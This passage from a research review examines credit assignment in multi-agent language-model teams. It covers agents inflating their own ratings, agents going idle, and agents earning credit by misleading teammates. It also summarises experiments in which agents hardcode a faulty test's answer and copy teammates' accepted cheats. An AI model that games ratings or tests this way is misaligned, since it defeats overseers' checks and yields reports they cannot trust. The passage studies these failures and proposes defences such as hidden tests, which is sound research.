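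Within those limits, an agent can still gain by rating unfairly. If both agents give every rating as 0.8, and self-ratings and partner ratings count equally, each has a share of 0.5. If the Solver then lowers its rating of the Thinker to 0.2, the Solver's share rises to about 0.62. Its reward goes from 1.10 to 1.12 when the answer is right and from −1.10 to −1.12 when it is wrong. Claiming a larger share therefore raises an agent's reward on average if the team is right more than half the time.

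Li and colleagues allow an adjustment that subtracts the agent's average share over several attempts at the same problem. An agent that exaggerates by the same amount every time then gains nothing. But it can still gain by claiming more in the attempts it expects to succeed, and the ratings would then reflect its confidence instead of its contribution.

The limit of 0.2 is also weaker than it looks, because GSPO, the optimiser in the SEPO tests, compares several attempts at the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If all four attempts are right and an agent's rewards are 1.08, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.12, the rescaled values are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. In a group with two right and two wrong answers and equal shares, they are 1 and −1. So when every answer is right, small differences in the ratings can affect training as much as the difference between right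 and wrong does in a mixed group. Leaving the ratings out when every answer is right would keep the external result dominant.

The tests gave mixed results. With OLMo 3 7B, SEPO and the shared reward both reached 87.0% on MATH500. On AMC23, SEPO solved one more problem than the shared reward with that model but three fewer with a small Qwen model, again in single training runs. Li and colleagues do not guarantee that the ratings measure real contributions, and they warn that agents may exploit the ratings.

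### Shared reward and idle agents

Giving every agent the same external result avoids these problems with ratings, but it has a reputation for producing idle agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues examined this in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), using teams trained with ReMA, an existing method. A planning agent sets out what to do and a reasoning agent carries it out, taking turns until they have an answer. Every turn gets the same credit from the final result.

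The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's access to that agent's message and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less than the planner and often returned blank messages or repeated what the planner had written.

| Team | Correct on MATH500 |
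|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% |
| After training with ReMA | 74.4% |
| The same, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| After training with the new method | 78.4% |

The drop after ReMA training is only three problems out of 500, so the change in influence is the stronger evidence of idleness.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reasoning agent's idleness to the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each run by its number of turns. Each turn of a successful two-turn run counts for 1/2, and each turn of a successful six-turn run for 1/6. Runs with idle agents had fewer turns early in training, so the formula reinforced them more strongly. This differs from the moral hazard of agents that skip queries to save effort, because the reasoning agent saves nothing by sending a blank message.

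Zhang and colleagues' argument is incomplete because dividing by a smaller number gives a short failed run a larger penalty per turn than a long one, not a smaller penalty as they say. The formula therefore exaggerates the effect of short runs on training whether they succeed or fail, and favours them only where they do better than average. Removing the division reduced the idleness but didn't end it, which suggests that the formula was only part of the cause.

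The new method also credits each message for its influence, measured by how much the probability of the next message depends on it, averaged over similar messages from other runs. It also rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again when that helps. Together, the changes raised the score to 78.4%, with 20 more problems solved than ReMA.

Rewarding influence alone is risky because a misleading instruction can change the next message as much as a helpful one. An agent could therefore earn credit by misleading its colleague. Zhang and colleagues combine influence with the final result, which limits this risk in the same way as the external check in SEPO.

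Park also looked for free-riding and found little. Swapping one trained agent for an untrained copy changed the grader's average score by no more than 0.03 under any of the three rules. Park concludes that no team relied on a single agent. But replacing an idle agent would also change the score very little, so this test can't rule out free-riding. The grader also gives high marks to failed code, which makes the test even less sensitive. A test of free-riding should replace each agent in turn and measure the true pass rate.

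### Credit for a teammate's accepted cheat

All these signals affect an agent through its own training, but a score can also influence agents that only see it attached to someone else's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The models' weights never changed, and the agents received no reward.

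Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents cheated, for example by writing code that returned the faulty answer for that one input. In the team versions, agents could read a shared file with their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code that passed the visible tests "accepted" and all other code "rejected".

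This label is a small example of a misaligned attribution rule, because an agent can turn a rejection into an acceptance only by making its program worse. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before the file contained any work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and weren't given the sentence. If each agent independently has a 33% chance of cheating, a team of four has an 80% chance that at least one member cheats in the first round.

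Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that difference could arise because certain problems are easier to cheat on, so Vaid also planted cheats in the file and varied their number.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
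| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the other experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so their exact rates may not apply to other models.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because the code shows them how to pass the test. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, which supports the first explanation. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second explanation because the rejected code still shows how to pass. Most agents copied a cheat that the automatic check had rejected. When another model reviewed the code instead, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them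 still cheated.

Honest work can also lead teammates to cheat if the check wrongly blames the agents who did it. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none did when they saw an empty file.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems only while the agent could remember the first problem. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

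Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating didn't spread on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

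Warnings helped most when they came before the credit. When an honest agent sent a chat warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, and 82% did if it was labelled "accepted". With one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. A similar warning in the shared file, above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

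In a working research system, false proofs that passed an automatic check entered a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

Vaid recommends labelling work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests. Vaid also recommends giving honest agents a way to warn the team first and to get a wrong acceptance reversed. Hidden tests would address the original fault, because a program written to pass one visible test would no longer earn credit. They wouldn't remove the example from the file, and Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would stop them from spreading.
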